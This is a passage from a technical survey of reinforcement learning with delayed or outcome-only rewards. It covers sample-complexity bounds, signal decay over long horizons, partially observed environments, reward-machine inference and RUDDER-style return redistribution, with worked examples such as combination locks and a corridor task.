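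The upper bound for the optimistic algorithm still holds here, but it is useless because each of the exponentially many directions leads to its own state, which makes C_cov exponential too. Outcome rewards are thus almost as good as per-step rewards when a problem is learnable because of its coverage, but they can be far worse when it is learnable because of the form of its reward.

### The cost of one noisy score

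Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how the number of episodes needed grows with the horizon when the dataset is fixed. Their algorithm alternates between choosing a value function and a reward model jointly, preferring the most pessimistic pair that fits the data, and shifting the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. It needs about H⁴ · C_sa / ε² episodes, where C_sa is evaluated for the best policy. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

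This bound can't be compared directly with the earlier H³, which looks better, because the returns are on different scales. Ren and Xie let each step's reward be as large as 1, so the return can reach H, while the two earlier papers cap the return at 1. An error of ε on a scale from 0 to H is an error of ε/H on a scale from 0 to 1, so converting the earlier bounds to Ren and Xie's scale multiplies them by H².

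| Result | Bound as stated | Largest return assumed | Bound if returns can reach H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, fixed data with pessimism | H³ · C_sa / ε² | 1 | H⁵ · C_sa / ε² |
| Chen and colleagues, exploring agent | H³ · C_cov · d / ε² | 1 | H⁵ · C_cov · d / ε² |
| Ren and Xie, fixed data with pessimism | H⁴ · C_sa / ε² | H | H⁴ · C_sa / ε² |

On the common scale, the newer result for fixed data is better by a factor of H. But if a task gives a single score of 0 or 1 at the end, the return never exceeds 1, so the H³ bound applies directly and is the smaller of the two.

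The example showing that H⁴ is unavoidable is a deterministic chain with one state per step, two actions and a C_sa of at most 2. It is hard because of noise, not exploration or coverage. The score has to equal the true return only on average and can be off by an amount of order H. A rough calculation gives the same rate. From n episodes of random actions, an agent can estimate the difference between the two actions at one step to within about H/√n. It may choose the wrong action wherever the true difference is smaller than that, and over H steps these mistakes can lower the return by about H²/√n. Setting this loss equal to ε gives n = H⁴/ε².

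If the agent observed each reward separately, the noise at each step would be of order 1, and the same calculation would give H²/ε². If the scores were exact, the chain would be easy even without per-step rewards, because each episode would supply an exact linear equation and about H sufficiently varied episodes would determine every difference. Ren and Xie themselves compare their rate with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for per-step rewards in general, and attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one number.

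### When every step must succeed

These bounds all assume that the return is a sum. Some tasks succeed only if every step does, so the outcome is a product of step successes, each 0 or 1. Ren and Xie prove that, for such tasks, no algorithm learning from a fixed dataset of fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes can guarantee an expected loss below 1/8, even if the environment is deterministic and C_sa is at most 2. For 30 steps, this threshold is about 268 million episodes.

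A combination lock with H binary digits illustrates the problem. A random attempt has a 1 in 2^H chance of opening it, and a failed attempt rules out only one combination. If the lock instead showed which digits were right, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

Ren and Xie use a coefficient κ to measure how much information about the step rewards is lost when only the outcome is observed. It is the worst-case ratio, over pairs of candidate sets of step rewards, of the average squared difference between the step rewards to the average squared difference between the outcomes they predict. In the lock, two combinations that differ in one digit give different outcomes for only 2 of the 2^H possible attempts, so κ is at least 2^(H−1). If κ and a related coefficient for value updates are small, and the outcome has a suitable step-by-step structure, a generalized version of their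 algorithm needs only polynomially many episodes.

The lock becomes a problem with an additive reward if the state records whether all the digits so far are right and the last step earns 1 when they all are. The theorem of Jia and colleagues then applies, but coverage is bad. Random attempts get every digit right only once in 2^H episodes on average, whereas the best policy always does, so the exponential factor now comes from the coverage coefficient, C_sa = 2^H, instead of the form of the reward.

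### Signal decay and the critical horizon

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies the narrower problem of how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether one particular step was good or bad. The process moves through abstract states, such as "valid so far" for a partial proof, and follows the same rules after that step in either case. At most a fraction η of the statistical difference between the two cases survives each later step, where η is a contraction coefficient between 0 and 1. For a process that is either on track or off track and switches with probability p at every step, η is (1 − 2p)², which is 0.81 for p = 0.05.

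If the difference right after step t is Δ² (measured by the χ²-divergence, which compares two probability distributions), at most η^(H−t) · Δ² of it remains in the outcome. A test with a total error probability of at most α therefore needs at least

(1 − α)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

outcomes, which grows exponentially with the distance to the end. Conversely, n outcomes can reveal the effect of a step only if it lies within about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps of the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon.

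The paper's worked case is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. The critical horizon is about 47 steps at η = 0.85 and about 72 at η = 0.90. Emadi concludes that the process needs at least one intermediate inspection at 0.85, while final testing is enough at 0.90. The conclusion for 0.90 is less secure, because being within the horizon is only a necessary condition and the matching upper bound is for a constructed example. More data extend the horizon slowly. At η = 0.85, doubling the number of wafers adds about four steps, and a 100-step horizon would take about 57 million wafers.

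Running many continuations from the same starting point has limited benefit. If the outcomes of W continuations have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as W grows. With ρ = 0.2, 500 continuations are equivalent to about 5 independent ones, which extends the critical horizon by about 15 steps at η = 0.90. For a language model solving grade-school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and the effective number of independent continuations levelled off at 2.2.

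This limit applies when the continuations share errors that the analysis treats as random. If the starting point is fixed exactly and the agent samples each continuation independently, the outcomes are uncorrelated, and additional continuations keep improving the estimate of that point's value.

Intermediate inspections help more, because the signal only has to last until the next inspection. If η is the same at every step, even spacing is best. To keep the data requirement polynomial, the number of inspections must grow at least as fast as H/log H, which is almost proportional to the horizon H.

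Even when every step has a label, the result depends on how the agent combines the labels. If each of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the expected step score is 99 out of 100, but the probability that all the steps are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An agent that maximizes the sum of the step scores can therefore produce work that is mostly correct and still fails. Emadi found that 16 per cent of 50 reasoning chains from a language model had a step score of at least 0.80 but a wrong final answer. If the agent instead maximizes the product of the step probabilities, learning barely starts, because at 95 per cent accuracy per step the gradient is only about 0.006 times that of the sum. Emadi proposes training on the sum first and shifting towards the product as accuracy improves.

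### Why signal decay does not contradict the polynomial bounds

Jia and colleagues prove that polynomially many episodes are enough, while Emadi proves that exponentially many are necessary. Emadi reconciles the two results through coverage, which gets exponentially worse with the horizon when any step can fail. Suppose the process cannot recover from an error, and the policy that collected the data gets each step right with probability p. That policy is still on track after H steps with probability p^H, whereas a perfect policy always is. The coverage coefficient C_sa is therefore at least (1/p)^H, so the polynomial bound contains a factor exponential in H. Over 100 steps, (1/p)^H is about 38,000 for p = 0.9 but only 2.7 for p = 0.99.

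The theorems also measure different things. If errors are reversible, as in the process that switches between on track and off track, the data can cover both states well at every step, and C_sa need not grow. Judging an early step from outcomes is still exponentially hard, but the step also has little effect on the outcome. With p = 0.05, being on track 50 steps before the end raises the chance of finishing on track by only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percentage point. A reward model that misjudges such a step makes almost no error in the expected return, which is the error Jia and colleagues bound.

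A step with little effect under one policy can be decisive under another. In the combination lock, the first digit barely changes the chance of success if the agent guesses the remaining digits, but it determines whether an agent that knows them succeeds.

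## Hidden states: lower bounds and methods that recover the missing memory

The bounds so far are for agents that observe the full state. When part of the state is hidden, the same observation and action can lead to different rewards, and the agent can predict which one to expect only from earlier events.

### Why a hidden state looks like a dependence on history

Suppose the reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state s and the action a. An agent that cannot observe s can at best predict the average reward over the states that are still possible after the history h:

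E[r | h, a] = Σ_s b(s | h) · r(s, a)

Here b is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history. Although the environment's reward rule has no memory, the agent's best prediction of the reward can depend on everything it has observed, because it depends on the belief. In the corridor task, the belief settles on green or red at the first step, and this determines the predicted reward for a left turn eleven steps later.

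A table with one entry per history could represent any such prediction, but it would be far too large. With O possible observations and A actions, there are O^t · A^(t−1) histories up to the observation at step t. With ten observations and four actions, that is about 2.6 quadrillion histories at step 10. Almost none would occur twice, so the agent needs a way to pool data from different histories that require the same prediction.

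### A lock that shows nothing

In the worst case, the number of episodes an agent needs grows exponentially with the horizon. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016). The standard example is again the combination lock, but now the agent can't see the state that records whether all the digits so far are right, and every observation is the same.

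A lock with 20 binary digits can therefore take about a million attempts. If the agent could see the hidden state, it would notice each wrong digit immediately, and the problem's coverability would be at most 4 (two states times two actions), however long the combination. The hidden state is a separate obstacle from signal decay, which can hide the effect of an early step even when every state is visible.

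### A context that stays fixed for the episode

Sometimes the only hidden fact is a context that does not change during the episode, such as the type of user a web application is serving. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. At the start of each episode, the environment picks one of M MDPs at random. The agent observes the state throughout but is not told which MDP it is in. The corridor task has this form with M = 2, except that the light reveals the context at the first step.

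Kwon and colleagues prove that even with this limited hiding, finding an ε-optimal policy can take on the order of (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and M the number of contexts. If SA is 60, the factor (SA/M)^M is 8,000 for three contexts and a million for six. The bound is exponential in the number of contexts, but not in the horizon if the number of contexts is fixed.

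The construction behind the lower bound has deterministic transitions, and only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, in only one of the contexts. Every other sequence earns nothing and gives no information. A version with two contexts shows how this can happen even though the agent sees which states it reaches.

| | Right first action | Wrong first action |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | Continue; the right second action earns 1 | Dead end |
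| Context 2 | Dead end | Continue; no second action earns anything |

The agent continues in half of the episodes and reaches a dead end in the other half, whichever action it takes first, so its progress carries no information about whether that action was right. With ten actions at each step, it has to search 100 pairs of actions and try each pair several times, because even the right pair earns a reward in only half of its episodes.

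The problem becomes easy if the agent learns the context after each episode. The first action was right if the episode continued in context 1 and wrong if it continued in context 2. The agent needs at most ten episodes to find the right first action, and about 20 more on average to find the second. Kwon and colleagues prove more generally that, when the agent learns the context after each episode, its total loss over K episodes is at most about HS√(MAHK), relative to what its planning method could achieve with the true model. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero at a polynomial rate, without further assumptions about the MDPs.

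If the context is hidden, the agent can try to infer it from how the episode went. Kwon and colleagues tested this with seven contexts, 15 states and three actions. Starting from a good initial model, an algorithm that inferred the contexts did as well as one that was given them, but starting from a poor one, it settled on a worse policy. Finding a good initial model took a million short episodes in a smaller problem with three contexts, and failed when the MDPs were too similar.

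### Observations that reveal the state

The lock is hard because its observations are the same in every hidden state. The revealing condition rules this out. It uses a matrix for each step, with one column per hidden state. Each column lists the probabilities of the possible sequences of the next m observations for each choice of the m − 1 actions in between. Chen, Wang and colleagues call the problem m-step α-revealing if this matrix has a left inverse, at least for the states the agent can reach, with a norm of at most 1/α. This inverse converts the probabilities of the observations into the probabilities of the hidden states, and it increases errors by a factor of at most 1/α.

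Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty, and a warning lamp lights with probability 0.4 if the machine is sound and 0.6 if it is faulty. A single observation is weak evidence of the machine's state, but the lamp lights at different rates in the two states, and α is the difference, 0.2. If the probabilities were 0.49 and 0.51, α would be 0.02. If both were 0.5, the lamp would give no information about the state, and the condition would fail.

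When returns are at most 1 and there are at least SA possible observations, the best known algorithms find an ε-optimal policy within about

S² · O · A^m · H³ / (α² ε²)

episodes. This is polynomial in the horizon for a fixed m. Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.02 multiplies the bound by 100. Chen, Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which for m of at least 2 is on the order of

(S^1.5 + SA) · √O · A^(m−1) / (α² ε²).

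The dependence on α and the exponential growth with m are therefore unavoidable. The factor A^(m−1) arises because an agent may have to perform one particular sequence of m − 1 actions, as in a combination lock, before it observes anything informative.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that achieves a polynomial bound. The algorithm keeps every model of the environment that explains the data almost as well as the best one. From these, it picks the model that allows the highest return, runs the best policy for that model, adds the new episodes to the data and repeats. Liu and colleagues note that this needs few episodes but a lot of computation.

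The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the hidden state in the corridor task includes the colour of the light, the task fails the condition for every m below 12, because the corridor and the junction look the same whatever colour the light was. Yet the task is easy, since the *past* observations determine the state. Liu and colleagues distinguish their condition, which concerns future observations, from conditions that concern past observations.

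Liu and colleagues' results also extend to a reward that depends on the whole trajectory and arrives only at the end. In the corridor, the reward function can then take the colour from the first observation, so the hidden state needs to contain only the agent's position and the condition holds. However, they assume that the agent knows the reward function. An agent that has to learn it faces the same difficulty in another form, because it must learn a function of entire trajectories.

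### Seeing the hidden state afterwards

In some applications the hidden state becomes known later. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, give the examples of a robot that trains in a laboratory with motion capture but relies on a cheap camera once deployed, and a data centre where a job's running time is unknown until it finishes. During training, the agent chooses its actions from observations alone and receives the full sequence of hidden states after each episode. It does not receive them after training, so it still needs a policy that uses the history.

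Their algorithm, HOP-B, counts how often each hidden state led to each observation and to each next state. It adds a bonus to the reward of states and actions it has rarely visited, computes the best history-based policy for the estimated model, runs it, and updates the counts when the hidden states arrive. With S hidden states and a reward of at most 1 per step, it needs about

(S·O·H⁵ + S·A·H⁴) / ε²

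episodes. No algorithm can do better than S·O/ε² in general. If returns are at most 1, as in the bound for revealing problems, the powers of H fall to 3 and 2.

The parameter α does not appear, so the observations may reveal very little about the state. In the lock with 20 binary digits, the hidden states show the first wrong digit after each failure. The agent corrects that digit and opens the lock after at most 20 failures, instead of about a million.

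HOP-B also assumes a known reward function. If the reward is unknown but depends only on the hidden state and the action, the agent can use the revealed states to count how often each state–action pair occurred in an episode, and then fit the rewards by least squares, as in the earlier sections. When it acts, it still has to average the fitted rewards over its belief about the hidden state.

### Logged actions from someone who saw more

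An agent that learns from records has a further problem if the person who chose the actions knew something that isn't in the records. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* gives the example of a doctor whose choice of treatment depends partly on unrecorded signs, such as the severity of symptoms. Suppose half of the patients are at high risk, and the doctor treats 90 per cent of them aggressively but only 10 per cent of the others.

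| Probability of recovery | Aggressive treatment | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Low-risk patients | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average in the records | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Average if all patients received it | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Aggressive treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery by 0.2. But the patients who received it in the records recovered less often, because most of them were at high risk. A reward model that does not receive the risk level converges to a recovery rate of 0.45 for aggressive treatment and 0.65 for standard care. An agent that optimizes this model gives everyone standard care, and 45 per cent recover instead of 65 per cent. More records of the same kind reduce the agent's uncertainty without correcting the error.

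The paper's remedy uses neighbouring observations as proxies for the hidden part of the state. A patient's recorded condition an hour ago is correlated with the hidden risk, but it has no further effect on the reward once the full current state is fixed. The way the current observation and reward vary with the previous observation therefore gives a set of linear equations. Solving them yields the expected reward of a policy that acts only on recorded information. This requires two assumptions:

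- There is an additional "null" observation before the first step, which serves as a proxy for the initial state.
- For each action, the matrices that relate the previous observation to the current observation and to the full current state are invertible.

The second assumption fails if the environment draws a new context at every step, since past observations then carry no information about the present context. The assumption also requires as many possible observations as full states, because an invertible matrix must be square. The paper's simulation has four recorded levels of severity but eight full states, because each level occurs with two hidden risk profiles. The simulation as described therefore does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, although grouping several past observations together might supply enough values.

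In that simulation, the corrected method earned about 1.4 per cent more than a naive learner over 1,000 episodes. The correction applies only to the reward, so the model of how patients' conditions change still averages over the doctor's choices.

### Reward machines

When only a few events in the history matter, an agent can track them with a small automaton. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards. It begins in a fixed start state, and for each machine state and event, it specifies the next machine state and the reward. A labelling function converts each step in the environment into an event, such as "picked up the key".

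*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a correct reward machine as one that, for every trajectory, outputs exactly the sequence of rewards that the environment gives. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) uses the term "finite reward automaton" for a reward machine with finitely many reward values, and notes that this is a Mealy machine, the standard name for an automaton with outputs.

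The corridor task needs only a small machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Green light | G | 0 |
| Start | Red light | R | 0 |
| G or R | Step along the corridor | Unchanged | 0 |
| G | Turn left / turn right | End | 1 / 0 |
| R | Turn left / turn right | End | 0 / 1 |

The agent then treats the pair of observation and machine state as its state. "Junction, G" and "junction, R" are different states, so the current pair and the action determine the reward. Any standard algorithm for MDPs therefore applies. The machine stays the same size however long the corridor is, whereas a window of recent observations would have to grow with it. Recurrent networks and transformers, which world-model agents use, have to learn to keep a similar memory in their activations.

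A reward machine gives the agent memory but leaves the reward as sparse as before. The agent in the corridor still receives no reward until the last step, and it also has to learn the reward machine.

### Learning a machine by running experiments

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) and *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) each present a framework that uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two types of query. The answer to a membership query gives the outputs that a given sequence of events produces. The answer to an equivalence query either confirms that a proposed automaton is correct or gives a sequence on which it fails.

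L* records the answers in a table, with event sequences as rows and continuations as columns. In the corridor task, the row for "green" has a 1 under "left" and a 0 under "right", and the row for "red" has the opposite. The rows differ, so the two sequences must lead to different machine states. The row for "green, corridor" is identical to the row for "green", so they can share a state. The table defines a machine once every extension of a row by one event matches an existing row, and identical rows remain identical when the same event is added to both sequences. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct machine.

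In reinforcement learning, the environment is the teacher. To answer a membership query, the agent has to make the sequence of events happen, which may take several attempts if its actions sometimes fail. Rens and colleagues compute the policy that produces the sequence in the fewest expected steps, including any restarts. Nobody can answer an equivalence query directly, so they ask a domain expert for an average reward that the task should allow. The agent then works as follows:

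1. It runs membership queries until the table defines a machine.
2. It computes the best policy for that machine and the average reward the machine predicts for it.
3. If the prediction is below the expert's figure, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it receives a reward that contradicts the machine.
4. Otherwise, it follows the policy for as long as the rewards match.
5. After a contradiction, it adds the new sequence to the table and starts again.

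Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually earns at least the figure the expert asks for, provided that figure is achievable. The learned machine may still be wrong in places the policy never visits. In the two-step example with returns of 0.40 and 0.39, asking for 0.40 forces the agent to explore and discover its mistake, but asking for 0.39 does not.

Rens and Raskin tested their version on a grid where the agent needs a treasure map, then equipment or a guide, then the treasure, and finally a buyer. The agent learned the correct machine in every trial, after an average of about 240 to 340 query attempts, even when a quarter of its actions failed. With the machine, it earned an average total reward of 495 to 1,459 over 2,000 actions, depending on how often its actions failed. Random actions earned about −1,800. These totals exclude the actions used for queries.

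Rens and colleagues counted the membership queries their agent needed on three small grid tasks: 835 for a treasure hunt, 6,060 for an office robot that delivers mail and doughnuts, and 850 for the "Cube problem", a 5 × 5 grid with two types of marked cell. The agent did much better than a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-function, which received the current observation and a count of each past observation. The comparison is weak because counts do not show the order of events, and Rens and colleagues describe the network as a reasonable baseline, not an excellent one. The experiments therefore show that the right memory helps, but not that the method outperforms recurrent networks.

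### Finding the events as well: hidden triggers

L* must be given a labelling function in advance, which tells the agent that picking up a map is an event and that crossing an empty cell is not. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, remove this requirement with a method that looks for reward conflicts, which are pairs of steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. If the reward depends deterministically on the history, a difference earlier in the history must explain each conflict.

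The method assigns every step of every stored episode to a machine state before the step and one after it. An integer linear program, an optimization problem whose variables here are all 0 or 1, chooses the assignment under these constraints:

- Each step has exactly one assignment, every episode begins in the same machine state, and each step begins in the machine state where the last one ended.
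- The same step from the same machine state always leads to the same next machine state.
- The same step with the same machine states before and after it always has the same reward.

Among the assignments that satisfy the constraints, the program picks one with the fewest triggers (steps that change the machine state). It starts with two machine states and adds another whenever no solution exists.

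In the corridor task, a left turn at the junction earns 1 in some episodes and 0 in others. A machine with two states and a single trigger, such as the step that leaves a red light, resolves this conflict. Staying in the start state then records that the light was green, so this machine is smaller than the one in the table. The steps inside the corridor are identical in both types of episode, so none of them can be the trigger.

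Hyde and Santos call the combination of observed state and machine state an abstract reward MDP. It is an ordinary MDP, so the agent can learn a policy for it with Q-learning, which estimates the Q-function from experience. Whenever the agent meets a new conflict while acting in the real environment, it stores the episode, solves the program again and restarts Q-learning. Early solutions often picked the wrong trigger, but the resulting policies performed so badly that the agent soon met evidence against those solutions.

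The first tests used Officeworld, a grid in which the agent delivers coffee or mail, or patrols four rooms. The agent learned to perform optimally in all four tasks.

| Task | Machine states found | Stored episodes | Total solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Mail to the office | 2 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Coffee and mail to the office | 3.2 on average | 39 | 4,200 |
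| Patrol of four rooms | 4 | 44 | 12,000 |

Hyde and Santos also gave the finished abstract states to a deep Q-network and compared it with three recurrent networks that received only the original states. The network with abstract states learned at least as fast in every task, with the clearest advantage in the patrol task. The comparison does not include the effort of finding the machine. The reward was also so sparse that every network needed an optimal demonstration in every tenth episode.

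Another experiment measured the effect of delaying all reward until the end. In Breakfastworld, the agent cooks, eats and leaves. Cooking once reduces the reward by 0.1 and cooking a second time reduces it by 0.3, but a well-cooked meal gives a reward of 2 instead of 1. In the cumulative version, the agent receives the total reward only when it leaves. The harder task adds washing up.

| Task | Rewards along the way | Entire reward at the end |
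|---|---|---|
| Cook, eat, leave | 6.2 episodes stored, 4.4 seconds | 22.4 episodes stored, 1,103 seconds |
| Cook, eat, wash, leave | 10.8 episodes stored, 154 seconds | No stable solution in 100,000 seconds |

Intermediate rewards help because they record what happened during an episode. A penalty of 0.3 shows that the agent has cooked twice, so the program can split the episodes into groups before the later conflicts arise. With a single reward at the end, the program has to find all the triggers together, which takes more computation. This effect was measured on two small tasks with ten trials each, but it has the same cause as the difficulty of dividing a return among steps.

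### Memory for predicting what happens next

A reward machine that predicts every reward correctly may still not be enough for choosing actions. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a building with a locked room. To earn the reward, the agent must fetch a key, enter the locked room to reach the toilet, and then sit on a sofa in a different room. The smallest correct reward machine has two states, which record whether the agent has been to the toilet. It does not record whether the agent has the key, because the key has no direct effect on the reward. But the agent needs to know whether it has the key when it chooses where to go from the hallway.

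Wu and colleagues therefore add a transition machine, which has the same structure but predicts the next observation instead of the reward. The agent's state consists of the observation and the states of both machines. This matches Ni and colleagues' theorem that an optimal policy may need memory for predicting rewards, next observations, or both.

Their algorithm learns both machines from a fixed set of recorded episodes by merging states:

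1. It removes observation–action pairs that always have the same outcome, and events already known to change nothing.
2. It builds a tree with a separate node for every sequence of events in the data.
3. It merges two nodes if no observation and action has different recorded outcomes in them, and if all the further merges that this forces are also free of contradictions.
4. It learns the transition machine in this way, adds that machine's state to every observation, and then learns the reward machine.

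The order matters because a hidden cause of movement can look like a hidden cause of reward. If reaching the locked room earned the reward directly, going up from the hallway would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0. Recording the key in the transition machine removes this conflict, so the reward machine does not have to account for it.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with Hyde and Santos's integer program and with a method based on hidden Markov models.

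| Grid | State merging | Integer program | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 104 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 seconds | about 5,500 seconds | over 6,000 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 seconds | timed out | timed out |

The speed comes partly from additional information. State merging relies on event labels, which Hyde and Santos's method was designed to do without.

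On a 25 × 25 grid with 1,000 recorded episodes, the method took about seven minutes to find a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two states. When Wu and colleagues left out the step that adds the transition machine's state to the observations, the reward machine grew to 218 states and the run took seven and a half hours. A Q-learning agent that used the two small machines as its memory found the optimal policy on this grid.

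The algorithm can merge nodes that should stay separate if the data contain no contradiction between them. Suppose all the episodes in the corridor task come from an expert who always matches the light. In the node for "green", left earns 1, and in the node for "red", right earns 1. No action has different outcomes in the two nodes, so the algorithm merges them, and the resulting machine predicts a reward of 1 for either turn. Least squares makes the same mistake on such data. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the smallest correct machine if the data cover every transition and contain a contradiction between every pair of states that should remain separate.

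### What the methods assume about labels and noise

| Method | Event labels | Movement in the environment | Reward, given the history | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rens and colleagues | Given | May be random, but known in advance | Deterministic | Agent runs its own queries and can restart at any time |
| Hyde and Santos | Not needed | May be random and unknown | Deterministic | Agent adds episodes as it acts |
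| Wu and colleagues | Given | Deterministic | Deterministic | Fixed set of recorded episodes |

All three methods require discrete states or observations and a reward without noise. Noise is a serious problem for them because they treat every contradiction as evidence of a hidden state. If the corridor task occasionally gave the wrong reward, two episodes could be identical except for their final rewards. No deterministic machine can produce both, so Hyde and Santos's program would have no solution, however many machine states it added. Hyde and Santos suggest sampling the same history repeatedly and testing whether the reward distributions differ. A least-squares model averages the noise away, but it also averages over hidden causes.

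## Experiments that spread an episode's score over its steps

The automaton methods need discrete observations and noise-free rewards. For robots and video games, researchers usually fit neural networks instead and judge a redistribution of the score by how quickly an agent learns from it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that most of this work builds on.

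### RUDDER rewards changes in the predicted return

RUDDER trains a long short-term memory network to predict the episode's return at every step, using everything that has happened so far. If g_t is the prediction after step t, the new reward for that step is

r̂_t = g_t − g_(t−1), with g_0 = 0.

Each step's reward is the change in the prediction, so a step that raises the prediction immediately gets a positive reward, and a step that leaves it unchanged gets none. These rewards sum to the final prediction, g_H, because the intermediate predictions cancel. RUDDER then adds the remaining error, R − g_H, as a reward at the end, so the total equals the true return.

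Suppose the agent in the corridor task turns at random. The prediction is 0.5 when the light appears, stays at 0.5 through the corridor, and jumps to 1 or 0 at the turn. The first step therefore gets a reward of 0.5, the corridor steps get 0, and the turn gets +0.5 if it matches the light and −0.5 if it does not. If the network did not remember the light, only the correction at the end would distinguish the two outcomes.

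The redistribution helps more when an early action matters, as in Ni and colleagues' active maze, where the agent has to fetch the cue. Suppose the agent fetches the cue in half of its episodes and then always turns correctly, but guesses in the other half. Its return averages 1 with the cue and 0.5 without it, so the predicted return starts at 0.75. Fetching the cue earns +0.25 immediately, however long the corridor is, and skipping it earns −0.25. But if the agent has not yet learned to use the cue, its return averages 0.5 either way, and fetching the cue earns nothing. The redistributed reward depends on the current policy, as a value function does, so the network has to be retrained regularly as the policy changes.

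### Return equivalence and the ideal redistribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Such processes rank all policies identically, so they have the same optimal policies. Redistributing rewards within each episode without changing their undiscounted total produces a process that is return-equivalent to the original. The earlier theorem from *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* is the version for partially observed environments.

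Many redistributions keep the total, but agents learn faster from some than from others. The ideal one leaves no reward to wait for: after every step, the expected sum of the later rewards is zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, if the original task gives its whole reward at the end, this happens exactly when the expected reward for step t is

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1)),

where q is the current policy's Q-function in the original task. RUDDER's differences between predictions estimate this quantity. The agent can then compare the actions in a state by averaging the immediate rewards they earn. These averages differ from the Q-values only by an amount that is the same for every action in that state. In the corridor, the rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 at the turn are exactly the random agent's advantages.

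Delayed rewards cause different problems for the two standard ways of estimating a Q-function. Temporal-difference learning updates each step's value from the value of the next step, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the delay. Monte Carlo learning averages whole returns, which include random variation from later events that the action did not affect.

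### Later states can hide the cause

A network can often predict the score from the last state alone. Suppose an agent picks up a key early in a game and the final screen shows the key in its inventory. A network can predict the score perfectly from the inventory at the last step, but this leaves all of the reward on that step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". It is a risk in any fully observed task with a single reward at the end, because the last state must contain everything that determines the reward.

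To remedy this, they give the network the changes between consecutive states instead of the states themselves. The key then appears in the input only at the step where the agent picks it up. For Atari games, however, the network also receives the current frame, so some of the shortcut remains. The training loss also includes the prediction error at every earlier step, weighted a tenth as much as the error at the final step, which favours networks that predict the score early.

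### RUDDER on small tasks and Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first used three small tasks, running 100 trials for each method and delay. In one, the agent can defuse a bomb, which affects the reward only at the end, or collect small rewards for running away. In another, the agent makes one choice, and then a long series of random events adds noise to the score. In the third, Trace-Back, the best policy moves up and then right, which gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50.

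The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to solve Trace-Back.

| Method | Delay of 20 steps | Delay of 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 1,049 | 1,237 |
| Best method based on potential shaping | 35,852 | 111,693 |
| SARSA(λ), a temporal-difference method | 273,060 | 454,031 |

The shaping methods took their potentials from RUDDER's redistribution, so they used similar information. They added to the delayed reward but left it in place, whereas RUDDER moved it. RUDDER was also significantly faster in the other two tasks, and its advantage grew with the delay.

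The Atari results are less one-sided. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 games, with three random seeds per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had a higher final score on 29, which is close to the half expected by chance. The gains were clearer on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards: Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest. In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen.

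Results varied widely between games. The final score in Asterix rose from 29,513 to 102,930, but the average score during training in Asteroids fell from 22,065 to 4,905. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most failures to the network, which learned slowly in Breakout, produced spurious rewards in Hero, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert, and suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk.

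The Atari version mixes an advantage computed from the game's own rewards with one computed from the redistributed rewards, to limit the damage from a poor network. The weight on the redistributed rewards falls as the prediction error grows, and reaches zero when the error is a fifth of its maximum. The Atari experiments therefore don't test redistribution alone.

### Uniform redistribution and randomized return decomposition

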